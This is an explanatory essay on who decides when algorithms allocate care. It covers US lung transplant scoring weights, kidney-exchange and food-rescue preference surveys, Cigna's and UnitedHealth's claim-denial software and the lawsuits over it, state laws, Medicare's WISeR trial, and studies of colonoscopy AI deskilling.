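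The committee then used the *analytic hierarchy process* to ask people what the weights should be. A participant compares two attributes at a time and says how much more important one is than the other. Suppose she considers urgency three times as important as height, and height twice as important as distance. To be consistent, she should consider urgency six times as important as distance, which gives weights of 67, 22 and 11 per cent. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method calculates the weights that best fit all of them.

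In 2020, 196 people completed the exercise. The OPTN had advertised it on its website and to patient groups, professional societies and regional meeting attendees, and asked them to share it. Participants gave more weight to children, patients who are biologically hard to match, and expected survival with and without a transplant. They generally gave less weight to efficiency and to past living donors, though participants from organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and arrange offers, cared more about efficiency.

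According to Miller and Alcorn, the participants gave about 40 per cent of the weight to biological disadvantages, but the committee's final policy gives them 15 per cent. Before settling on the final weights, the committee had a national registry simulate ten sets of weights in two rounds to estimate who would receive lungs and who would die waiting. AI helped the committee design the rule but does not run it. Researchers at MIT used machine learning on simulated data to chart the trade-offs between the committee's goals. Their charts showed, for example, that raising the weight for children above 30 per cent would not benefit children any further.

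The exercise also changed how the policy treated survival. Participants commented that one year was too short a period for measuring survival after a transplant, and the committee switched to five years after checking that it could predict five-year survival about as reliably. Because participants preferred equal weights for survival before and after transplant to the existing two-to-one ratio, the committee tested equal weights, and the final policy used them. Public comment ran from August to September 2021, and the Board approved the policy that December.

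The committee therefore set the weights, not the public. It decided after a small group of interested people had stated their priorities and simulations had shown what different weights might do. There is a reasonable argument for this order, because someone who gives 40 per cent to biology in a survey has not seen which patients would die as a result. But it leaves the committee with most of the power, and the survey can make its choice seem to have more public backing than 196 answers justify.

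### Blood type and distance: two corrections

Patients with type O blood need lungs from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The committee had reserved 5 points for blood type partly for this reason. On 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the launch, the OPTN changed how it distributed those points, giving type O patients the full 5, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. Blood type still counted for at most 5 per cent of the score. HRSA reports that transplants for type O patients then increased.

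This resembles the criteria drift among people who grade AI outputs, except that the OPTN found the fault only after seeing what happened to patients. Ten simulated scenarios had not been enough to get the scale right. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, finds that transplant rates rose and deaths on the waiting list fell under the new system, but that type O patients are still at a disadvantage. HRSA puts the rise in the lung transplant rate at 16 per cent after one year. Deceased donation has been growing for over a decade, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the scoring rule caused the whole increase.

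The 2026 correction was more contentious. Organ procurement organisations are supposed to offer lungs in the order of the ranking, but they sometimes skip candidates, which the OPTN calls allocation out of sequence. In October 2025, HRSA documented a rise in this practice that coincided with the 2023 policy. Skipping candidates bypasses the published criteria and makes it harder to tell whether a change such as the one for blood type is working. The proposed remedy would make the ranking easier to follow by moving nearby patients up, so that lungs travel less far and fewer hospitals appear near the top of the list.

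The lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system at that point, partly because out-of-sequence allocation was already falling towards its earlier level, according to the Board's meeting summary for 20 November 2025 (OPTN, 2025). If the Board insisted on acting, the committee recommended a 15 per cent weight for distance and the new curve, by nine votes to none with three abstentions. In its hurried modelling, distance weights above 15 per cent were associated with more deaths on the waiting list. The chosen option avoided most of the harm to children and type O patients, though short patients remained vulnerable. The Board adopted it as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, before any public comment.

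Patient groups objected to both the decision and the way the Board made it. In a letter to HRSA in February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) said it had seen no start date or timeline, so patients could not tell how their scores would change. The Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) argues that the Board overrode a unanimous expert committee and that the change will increase deaths among patients who are hard to match. The committee later voted to endorse this option as the least bad one, which complicates the claim that it was overridden. The concern about deaths is fair, but the modelling was too limited to confirm it or rule it out.

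Parts of the campaign also misdescribe the weights. One commenter on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says the Board took five points from biologically disadvantaged patients. The public numbers show that the five points came proportionally from every other attribute, and that the biological attributes together lost 0.83. Another commenter wants more points for past living donors, a disagreement about values that calculation can't resolve.

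The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026 and lapse after twelve months unless the Board adopts or replaces them following public comment, which closed on 3 July. An expiry date is a sensible safeguard for a hastily written specification, but it doesn't help a patient who loses her place in the meantime.

### The kidney policy is on hold

About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list, and the vast majority need a kidney. Kidneys are not yet allocated by continuous distribution. HRSA ordered the OPTN to stop new work on it from 1 July 2025 until the network had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation, which affects every organ. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* argues that the OPTN should understand the problems with its existing rules before it writes new ones. The OPTN (2025) listed the kidney project as paused that July, and one member of its kidney committee objected that work on continuous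 distribution and out-of-sequence allocation could continue at the same time.

The pause appears to have lasted, as HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026) covers new rules on donation, data and governance but announces no restart. Kidney allocation therefore still uses the kind of cutoff that lung allocation has dropped. The 20 per cent of candidates with the longest expected survival get priority for the 20 per cent of kidneys with the best expected quality, and a candidate just outside that group does not.

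### Fitting a kidney exchange to a survey

Researchers have tried to turn people's answers into an algorithm's weights more directly. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) deals with kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, but several sets often give the same number, so it needs a way to break the tie.

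The researchers first asked people online which facts about patients should count, and then built eight patient profiles from three of those facts. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before falling ill, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Other participants saw pairs of these profiles and chose which patient should get a kidney.

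A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turned the choices into a score for each profile. It assumes that people choose profile *i* over profile *j* with probability *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ), where *s* is the score. If one profile has a score of 1 and another 0.25, the model predicts that people will choose the first 80 per cent of the time. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored highest, and the older heavy drinker with a history of cancer scored lowest.

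In simulations, using the scores to break ties changed which kinds of patient received kidneys, but the exact scores hardly mattered as long as the order of the profiles stayed the same. The survey therefore didn't need to measure values precisely, partly because the software used the scores only after maximising the number of transplants. That may not hold for the lung policy, which adds points for values and predictions into one total. A few points can then decide the outcome, as they did for Ruth and Daniel.

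### Building a rule with the people it affects

WeBuildAI, a project by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), involved people who would be affected by the result. The team worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food and take it to organisations that serve people in need. Each time food comes in, someone has to decide where it goes, and the nearest organisation may not be the neediest.

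Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of their views. They could compare pairs of possible recipients and let software learn their priorities, or write a rule that gave points for factors such as travel time, poverty and how recently the organisation had received food. Participants then examined the models and chose the one that represented them better.

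For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With ten recipients, a recipient gets nine points for each first place, eight for each second place, and so on down to zero for last place. Participants also said how much each group's votes should count, and gave the staff the largest share.

Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues report that taking part made them see the process as fairer. In tests on past donations, the rule sent more food to places with greater need without making drivers travel much further. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been making decisions. The study covered one charity with willing participants, and misallocating food matters far less than misallocating lungs.

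Freedman and colleagues' participants answered questions about strangers and had no further part in the algorithm, while the food charity's participants could inspect and correct what the software had inferred about them. The charity's approach seems the better model for a public body, although it takes far more of each person's time and would be hard to repeat with thousands of patients.

### Can stated preferences bear the weight?

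All these methods assume that people have moral preferences steady enough to measure. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by putting the same questions about who should get a kidney to the same people in ten sessions over two weeks. On the questions that divided participants, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and more often when they found the choice difficult. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues (2025) found a similar range, 6 to 20 per cent, among more than 400 people. Some participants' overall priorities also shifted, and models trained on earlier answers became worse at predicting later ones.

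Random changes in people's answers distort a group's verdict less than they distort a model of one person. Suppose 60 per cent of people truly favour one patient, and everyone gives the wrong answer by accident 8 per cent of the time. Individuals would then change their answers between two sessions about 15 per cent of the time, but the group's split would only move from 60–40 to about 58–42. With 196 participants, chance differences in who takes part could easily shift the split by more than that. Averaging is harder to justify when someone changes her mind after thinking about it, because it gives equal weight to a view she has rejected. A survey that feeds into policy should therefore ask people again and ask why they changed their answers.

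A weighted sum may also misrepresent how people think. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about their choices of who should get a kidney. The participants used different procedures, including shortcuts to simplify hard choices, and some were unsure of their answers because they wanted to know more about the patients. Fixed weights can't express a rule such as considering age only when two patients are equally ill. The lung policy allows for some of this with curves and for more of it with exceptions. A hospital can ask a review board to judge a patient's case individually and give the patient more points than the formula does.

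Better statistics can't fix the problem of who takes part. The lung exercise reached people already connected to transplantation, and Freedman and colleagues' participants were online workers rather than patients. Public comment is no more representative. The Lung Transplant Foundation offered supporters a one-minute letter template, and nearly 350 people had used it before the 2026 comment window closed. Those letters show that an organised group cares strongly about the change, but they don't show what most patients think. The OPTN's best protection against unrepresentative input is to publish results by type of participant, as it did when it reported that procurement organisations valued efficiency more than other participants did.

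Averages can hide that kind of split. If 60 per cent of participants care only about urgency and 40 per cent only about distance, the average gives urgency a weight of 60 and distance a weight of 40, which matches no participant's view. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses averaging in a model with a majority and a minority, where the members of each group agree with one another. In that model, even when everyone answers honestly, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the two groups' views move apart. Letting each person's model vote, as the food charity did, keeps the disagreement visible, but someone still has to decide how many votes each group gets.

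## Health-insurance denials: who answers for the decision

A patient in the United States who is waiting for a lung transplant can look up the points that decide her place in the queue. But if her insurer refuses to pay for a blood test, she may get only a letter, signed by a doctor, stating that the test was not "medically necessary". The doctor is usually a medical director, a physician the insurer employs to review claims. Many states require a physician's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. In two disputes over software, at Cigna and at UnitedHealth, patients argue that this review did not happen or that the software had replaced it.

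### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum published details of a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". A team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, drew up a list of tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for each illness. Software checks claims against the list and puts those whose procedure doesn't match the diagnosis into a batch for refusal. A medical director then signs the whole batch electronically. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took ten seconds.

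Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. If the doctors had spent ten minutes on each claim, Cigna would have needed roughly 150 doctors working full-time on these claims.

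Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, replied that the company had been paying these claims before the system existed. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims the system approved, so the number of refusals can't show how strict the list was.

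Refusing a claim in the usual way can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screens it and a doctor reviews it. In 2014, Cigna's managers considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage, which the company had been paying for without looking at the files. They estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Reviewing those claims properly, at $200 each, would have cost about $3.6 million. Cigna added the test, which on these figures made financial sense only because nobody would check how the criterion applied to each patient.

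A medical director who disagreed with the list would have had to open the file, which takes far longer than a click, and Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. Patients who disagreed with a denial had to spend time contesting it. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay in a letter signed by Dopke. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it is hard to document a deficiency without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

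Few people would appeal to recover $350. Someone who expected an appeal to take fifteen hours would recover about $23 per hour, even if certain to win. Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

Two Cigna members later sued in California, accusing the company of breaking a state rule that requires a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, The Hospitalist reported. Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

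### UnitedHealth: predicting the length of a stay

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth acquired in 2020. The dispute concerns members of Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits.

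Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), they allege that UnitedHealth improperly hands the review of claims to the algorithm nH Predict.

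The health news outlet STAT had reported that managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Potter adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could have let one patient stay longer, but only by sending others home earlier.

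The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" also comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed their refusals, and that about 90 per cent of the appealed refusals were reversed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody has tested the other 9,980 refusals, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90 per cent too high for refusals in general. But very ill people may be less likely to appeal, however strong their case.

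UnitedHealth Group's defence is that nH Predict doesn't decide anything. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. It says they send doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's public criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. To qualify for a nursing facility, for instance, a patient must need daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only such a facility can provide.

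UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies, but says they set the schedule using their own clinical judgement. The dates matter because each review could end coverage. Suppose a patient needs 30 days of care, and each review carries a 10 per cent chance of wrongly ending her coverage. With a single review on day 29, her risk is 10 per cent. If the tool projects 20 days and the coordinator reviews her on days 20, 23, 26 and 29, her risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. The prediction would have more than tripled her risk, even though a physician would have made every refusal independently.

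The reports of a target and the defence could therefore both be true. Coordinators who can't refuse care can still use review dates, referrals upwards and discharge plans to influence how long a patient stays. A coordinator who thought the projection too short could keep approving care but, if the reports are right, at some risk to her job. It is less clear what a medical director risked by disagreeing.

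### What the court will decide

The court will probably never rule on whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is therefore about who decided, and even a correct refusal could break the contract if the promised staff did not make it.

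To support their claim for damages, the plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members paid too much for their insurance, because a policy without the promised review is worth less than one with it. If a jury accepted this argument, it would in effect put a price on human review, even for members whose claims were correctly refused. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that the request came more than a year after the deadline.

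UnitedHealth had also tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients' own cases, but the court refused, according to Becker's in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota went further in its *Order*. UnitedHealth must name the people who designed and approved nH Predict, and hand over documents about the tool's goals, coordinators' pay and discipline, and the work of the company's internal AI Review Board. It doesn't have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it.

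The District Court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and the tool together, the increase can't show how much either contributed.

The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth used the tool to refuse care.

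### Strategic and practical decision-makers

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to describe who had power in these cases. It distinguishes a *strategic decision-maker*, who chooses the algorithm and the goals it serves, from a *practical decision-maker*, who oversees single cases. Its main example is an employment service that uses software to recommend training for jobseekers. Politicians or managers set the goals, and caseworkers decide whether to follow each recommendation.

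The strategic decision-maker picks the algorithm *A* with the highest value of

*F*(*A*) = *g*(*A*) + *w*₁*ρ*₁(*A*) + *w*₂*ρ*₂(*A*) + …

where *g* measures the main objective, each *ρ* is a statistic about society, such as the change in women's unemployment, and each *w* is the weight on that statistic. But if caseworkers can override any recommendation, the result depends on them, and the strategic decision-maker has no control over it. Even if they may change only a small share of cases, a strategic decision-maker who ignores how they behave can choose the wrong algorithm.

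Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrate this with data on house prices in 506 areas. A classifier sorted the areas into cheap and expensive, while two fairness weights limited its reliance on sensitive attributes. They found that a wide range of other weights would have produced the same decisions in at least 99 per cent of cases. Someone allowed to change 1 per cent of the decisions could therefore in effect replace the chosen weights with quite different ones. Tschiatschek and colleagues see this as a transfer of power to the overseer. The result can also be read as less worrying, because the choice between such different weights affects only about five areas.

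At Cigna, Muney's team and the executives who approved the list made the strategic decisions, and the medical directors made the practical ones. The directors could formally have rejected any refusal in the batch, but without opening the files they had no information to base a rejection on. At UnitedHealth, the managers who adopted nH Predict and set the reported target made the strategic decisions, and the coordinators and medical directors made the practical ones.

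Tschiatschek and colleagues worry mainly about overseers who undermine the goals set by those above them, and recommend examining the reasons when someone often departs from the algorithm. That makes sense if the goals come from a democratic decision. But an insurer's goals include saving money, so the same scrutiny could punish an employee who is protecting a patient. A target of staying within 1 per cent of a projection is a strict form of this scrutiny.

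Tschiatschek and colleagues' point about information applies to insurers without this difficulty. Overseers who see only their own cases can't see the overall pattern of decisions, so they suggest showing overseers statistics on everyone's decisions. One of 122 medical directors might notice that a patient was being sent home too early, but only someone with access to all the files could see that it was happening to a thousand patients.

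### What the doctor's signature was for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for people in automated systems, and the list helps to show what the Cigna signature did. People in *corrective* roles improve the system's decisions by catching errors, offsetting bias or recognising when a general rule doesn't fit. People in *resilience* roles stop the system in an emergency, and those in *friction* roles slow it down. *Justificatory* roles supply reasons for decisions, and *dignitary* roles protect the dignity of the people affected. *Accountability* roles give others someone to hold liable or blame. People in *stand-in* roles serve as proof that something has been done, or represent human values. *Interface* roles connect the system to its users, and *warm body* roles preserve jobs.

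Van Terheyden needed situational correction from someone who would notice that the rule made no sense for a first test. A doctor who never opens the file can't provide that, and a signature every 1.2 seconds doesn't add much friction. Former employees' accounts suggest that the signature mainly served a stand-in role, as proof that a doctor had reviewed the claim. Approval fatigue can't explain the lack of review, because the process gave the doctors nothing to pay attention to.

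The signature may also have helped assign accountability, since it put a doctor's name on each letter. Elish's idea of a *moral crumple zone* applies here. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, who studied accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, argued that an operator who barely controls a system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers.

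The comparison with a pilot facing a failing autopilot fits only in part. Van Terheyden did at first suspect that Dopke had been careless with his case, and the press named her and three colleagues. But a pilot has seconds to act, whereas Cigna's medical directors signed denials for months and could have complained or refused, at some risk to their careers. The lawsuit names the company, and reporters also traced the list to Muney. The doctors' signatures did more to protect Cigna legally than to give patients someone to blame. A former official who helped devise the system said some executives had wondered whether it was lawful, and that the legal department approved it.

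Crootof and colleagues warn regulators about a related mistake, which is to add a person to make up for a weakness in an algorithm without asking whether that person will have the time, information and authority to do so. They call this the *MABA-MABA trap*, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They count over forty US government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions.

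### Does a written criterion make someone answerable?

If a signature means so little, it may seem better to hold people to account for the criteria, and the Cigna case offers some support for this. In the 2014 presentation, managers predicted how many claims the nerve-test rule would refuse, how much it would save, and that it would cause "a negative customer experience". Sixty thousand signatures a month reveal much less about anyone's intentions, and a regulator who wanted to know whether Cigna had acted fairly would learn more from the presentation than from thousands of refusal letters.

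But many people can help set a criterion. At Cigna, Muney's team wrote the original list, lawyers cleared the process, and other managers expanded the list. Medical directors were still signing the results more than a decade after the company first hired Muney to find savings. At UnitedHealth, responsibility is divided among naviHealth's designers, the executives who bought the company, the managers who set targets, the AI Review Board and the staff who use the tool. Each can plausibly say that someone else made the decision. For example, a designer can say that the tool only makes estimates, and a medical director can say that she never looked at those estimates.

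Patients are also badly placed to challenge a criterion. Van Terheyden knew nothing about PxDx when his bill arrived. The *Lokken* plaintiffs needed more than two years and a federal lawsuit to get an order naming the tool's designers, and under that order they still cannot see the rules. By contrast, the lung committee's weights were public before they were used to rank anyone, and patients could object to a vote. Specifying the criteria made the transplant network answerable partly because the law required it to publish them.

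Appeals have the opposite limitation, because they can correct a single decision, as van Terheyden's did, but the criterion stays the same unless the insurer uses the results to revise it. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy whom Crootof and colleagues cite, proposes that governments rely on institutions rather than individuals to oversee their algorithms. For an insurer, that could mean a regulator who compares each criterion with the outcomes of appeals. Patients would still need a person who can reopen their case.

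### State laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates who may deny care and what they must consider. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not software, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the patient's history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the treatment. Insurers may use software in their reviews, but it may not rely solely on data about groups, and state regulators may inspect it.

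Under this law, a medical director's signature alone would not be enough, because she has to consider the individual patient. Refusing claims in batches without reading the patients' files would seem to break it. The rule about group data is aimed at tools like nH Predict, which compare a patient with earlier patients, although an insurer could comply by adding a few facts from the patient's record.

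Other states set different limits. Texas's SB 815, from 2025, bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial on medical grounds individually, using independent judgement and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. None of the three laws, including California's, sets a minimum review time, so enforcement depends on inspectors obtaining records like Cigna's scorecards. The question of when a person's involvement is real also arises in European law on automated decisions.

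The state laws leave out many patients because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, or employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. Federal guidance from 2024 says that Medicare Advantage plans can't end care based on a predicted length of stay alone. UnitedHealth says it doesn't do this. The guidance doesn't restrict the use of predictions to schedule reviews.

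### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely requires approval before treatment. Potter puts the number of such requests at fewer than 400,000 in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), the trial requires prior approval for over a dozen procedures in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies review the requests and may use AI. Texas and Arizona laws on insurers don't govern the trial.

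The criteria are Medicare's existing coverage rules, which CMS says the trial doesn't change. A human clinician must review every refusal. On paper, then, a public body sets the criteria and a qualified person makes the final decision.

The early results of Medicare's trial of AI prior authorization have been poor. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape, while officials said advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the government's records. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says about 1,000 pages of these records show widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients.

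The EFF campaigns against this kind of government AI, and complaints can't establish how many refusals were wrong. CMS's own letters to the companies are stronger evidence. They became public in October, when Cohen and Guariglia (2026) used them in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* to argue for stricter legal limits on automated decisions by government. Hanson reports that between January and March, CMS confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals it questioned. CMS was therefore checking the companies' work from the start, but the problems it found were already affecting patients.

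The backlogs also expose a gap in the rule about clinicians, which requires someone to sign a refusal but not a delay. To a patient in pain, a delay may seem much the same as a refusal. California's law at least prohibits software from delaying care.

The companies' pay gives them a reason to refuse requests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS bases that pay on requests "that did not result in a paid claim". A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this deters wrong refusals only if patients appeal. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed about 12 per cent of refusals in 2023 and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. At that appeal rate, a company that refused only valid requests and lost every appeal would still keep 88 per cent of its payments. The real figure could be lower, because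 doctors can resubmit a request and the company earns nothing if Medicare eventually pays. CMS could strengthen the penalty by auditing a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and charging companies for the errors it found.

Senate Democrats tried to end the trial in July 2026, but the attempt failed in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Senators still had to take a public position on the programme, which no Cigna executive had to do when the company added the nerve test to its list.

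## Colonoscopy: does relying on AI erode skill?

Laws that require doctors to review software's proposals assume that the doctors could still do the work without the software. Much of the debate over that assumption concerns colonoscopy. In 2025, researchers reported that experienced doctors in Poland found fewer growths when working without AI after their clinics began using it routinely. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline.

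In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, benign growths in the lining that can turn into cancer. The doctor can remove them during the examination. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so hospitals use the rate to measure quality. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video. Accepting or rejecting each mark is ratification, but the doctor also has to look for growths the software missed.

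### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in November and December 2021. After that, the software was on some days and off others, in random order. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

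The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The rate fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

### Other explanations for the fall

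The study had no comparison group of clinics that never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. For example, Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

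The recorded differences between the patients are too small to explain the fall. Their median age dropped from 62 to 59, and adenomas are more common in older people. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 per cent of younger ones. For age alone to lower the rate by six points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points, far more than a three-year drop in the median suggests. The second period also had more men, which should have raised the rate slightly. But the researchers didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the two groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

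The colonoscopies *with* AI give some support to the idea that the patients had changed. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. A group of patients with fewer adenomas would lower detection rates both with and without AI. The figures also fit Budzyń and colleagues' explanation that exposure to AI had already weakened the doctors' performance. If that is right, they argue, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group also use it on other days.

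Margondai and colleagues find it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with the lack of a significant decline in the secondary outcomes. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The change was not statistically significant because the number varies so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a fall of a fifth.

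A more serious gap is the lack of withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out. If the doctors hurried more in the second period, they would have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. Chance may also have contributed, since the two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's own title, propose that the doctors may have reallocated their skill. A doctor who can rely on software to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the unaided ability that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate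 hypotheses, and called for trials to determine "whether this effect is genuine".

### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Unlike counting adenomas, this doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

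| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. When the analysis allows for differences between doctors, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after AI as before it. Without that adjustment, they seem to have kept over half of the gain, mostly because some of the doctors with low detection rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

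For the experienced doctors, the odds after AI were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with this trial's, so the two sets of results conflict less than the studies' conclusions do.

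The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. It may also matter that the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software. If they paid little attention to it, they would not have come to rely on it.

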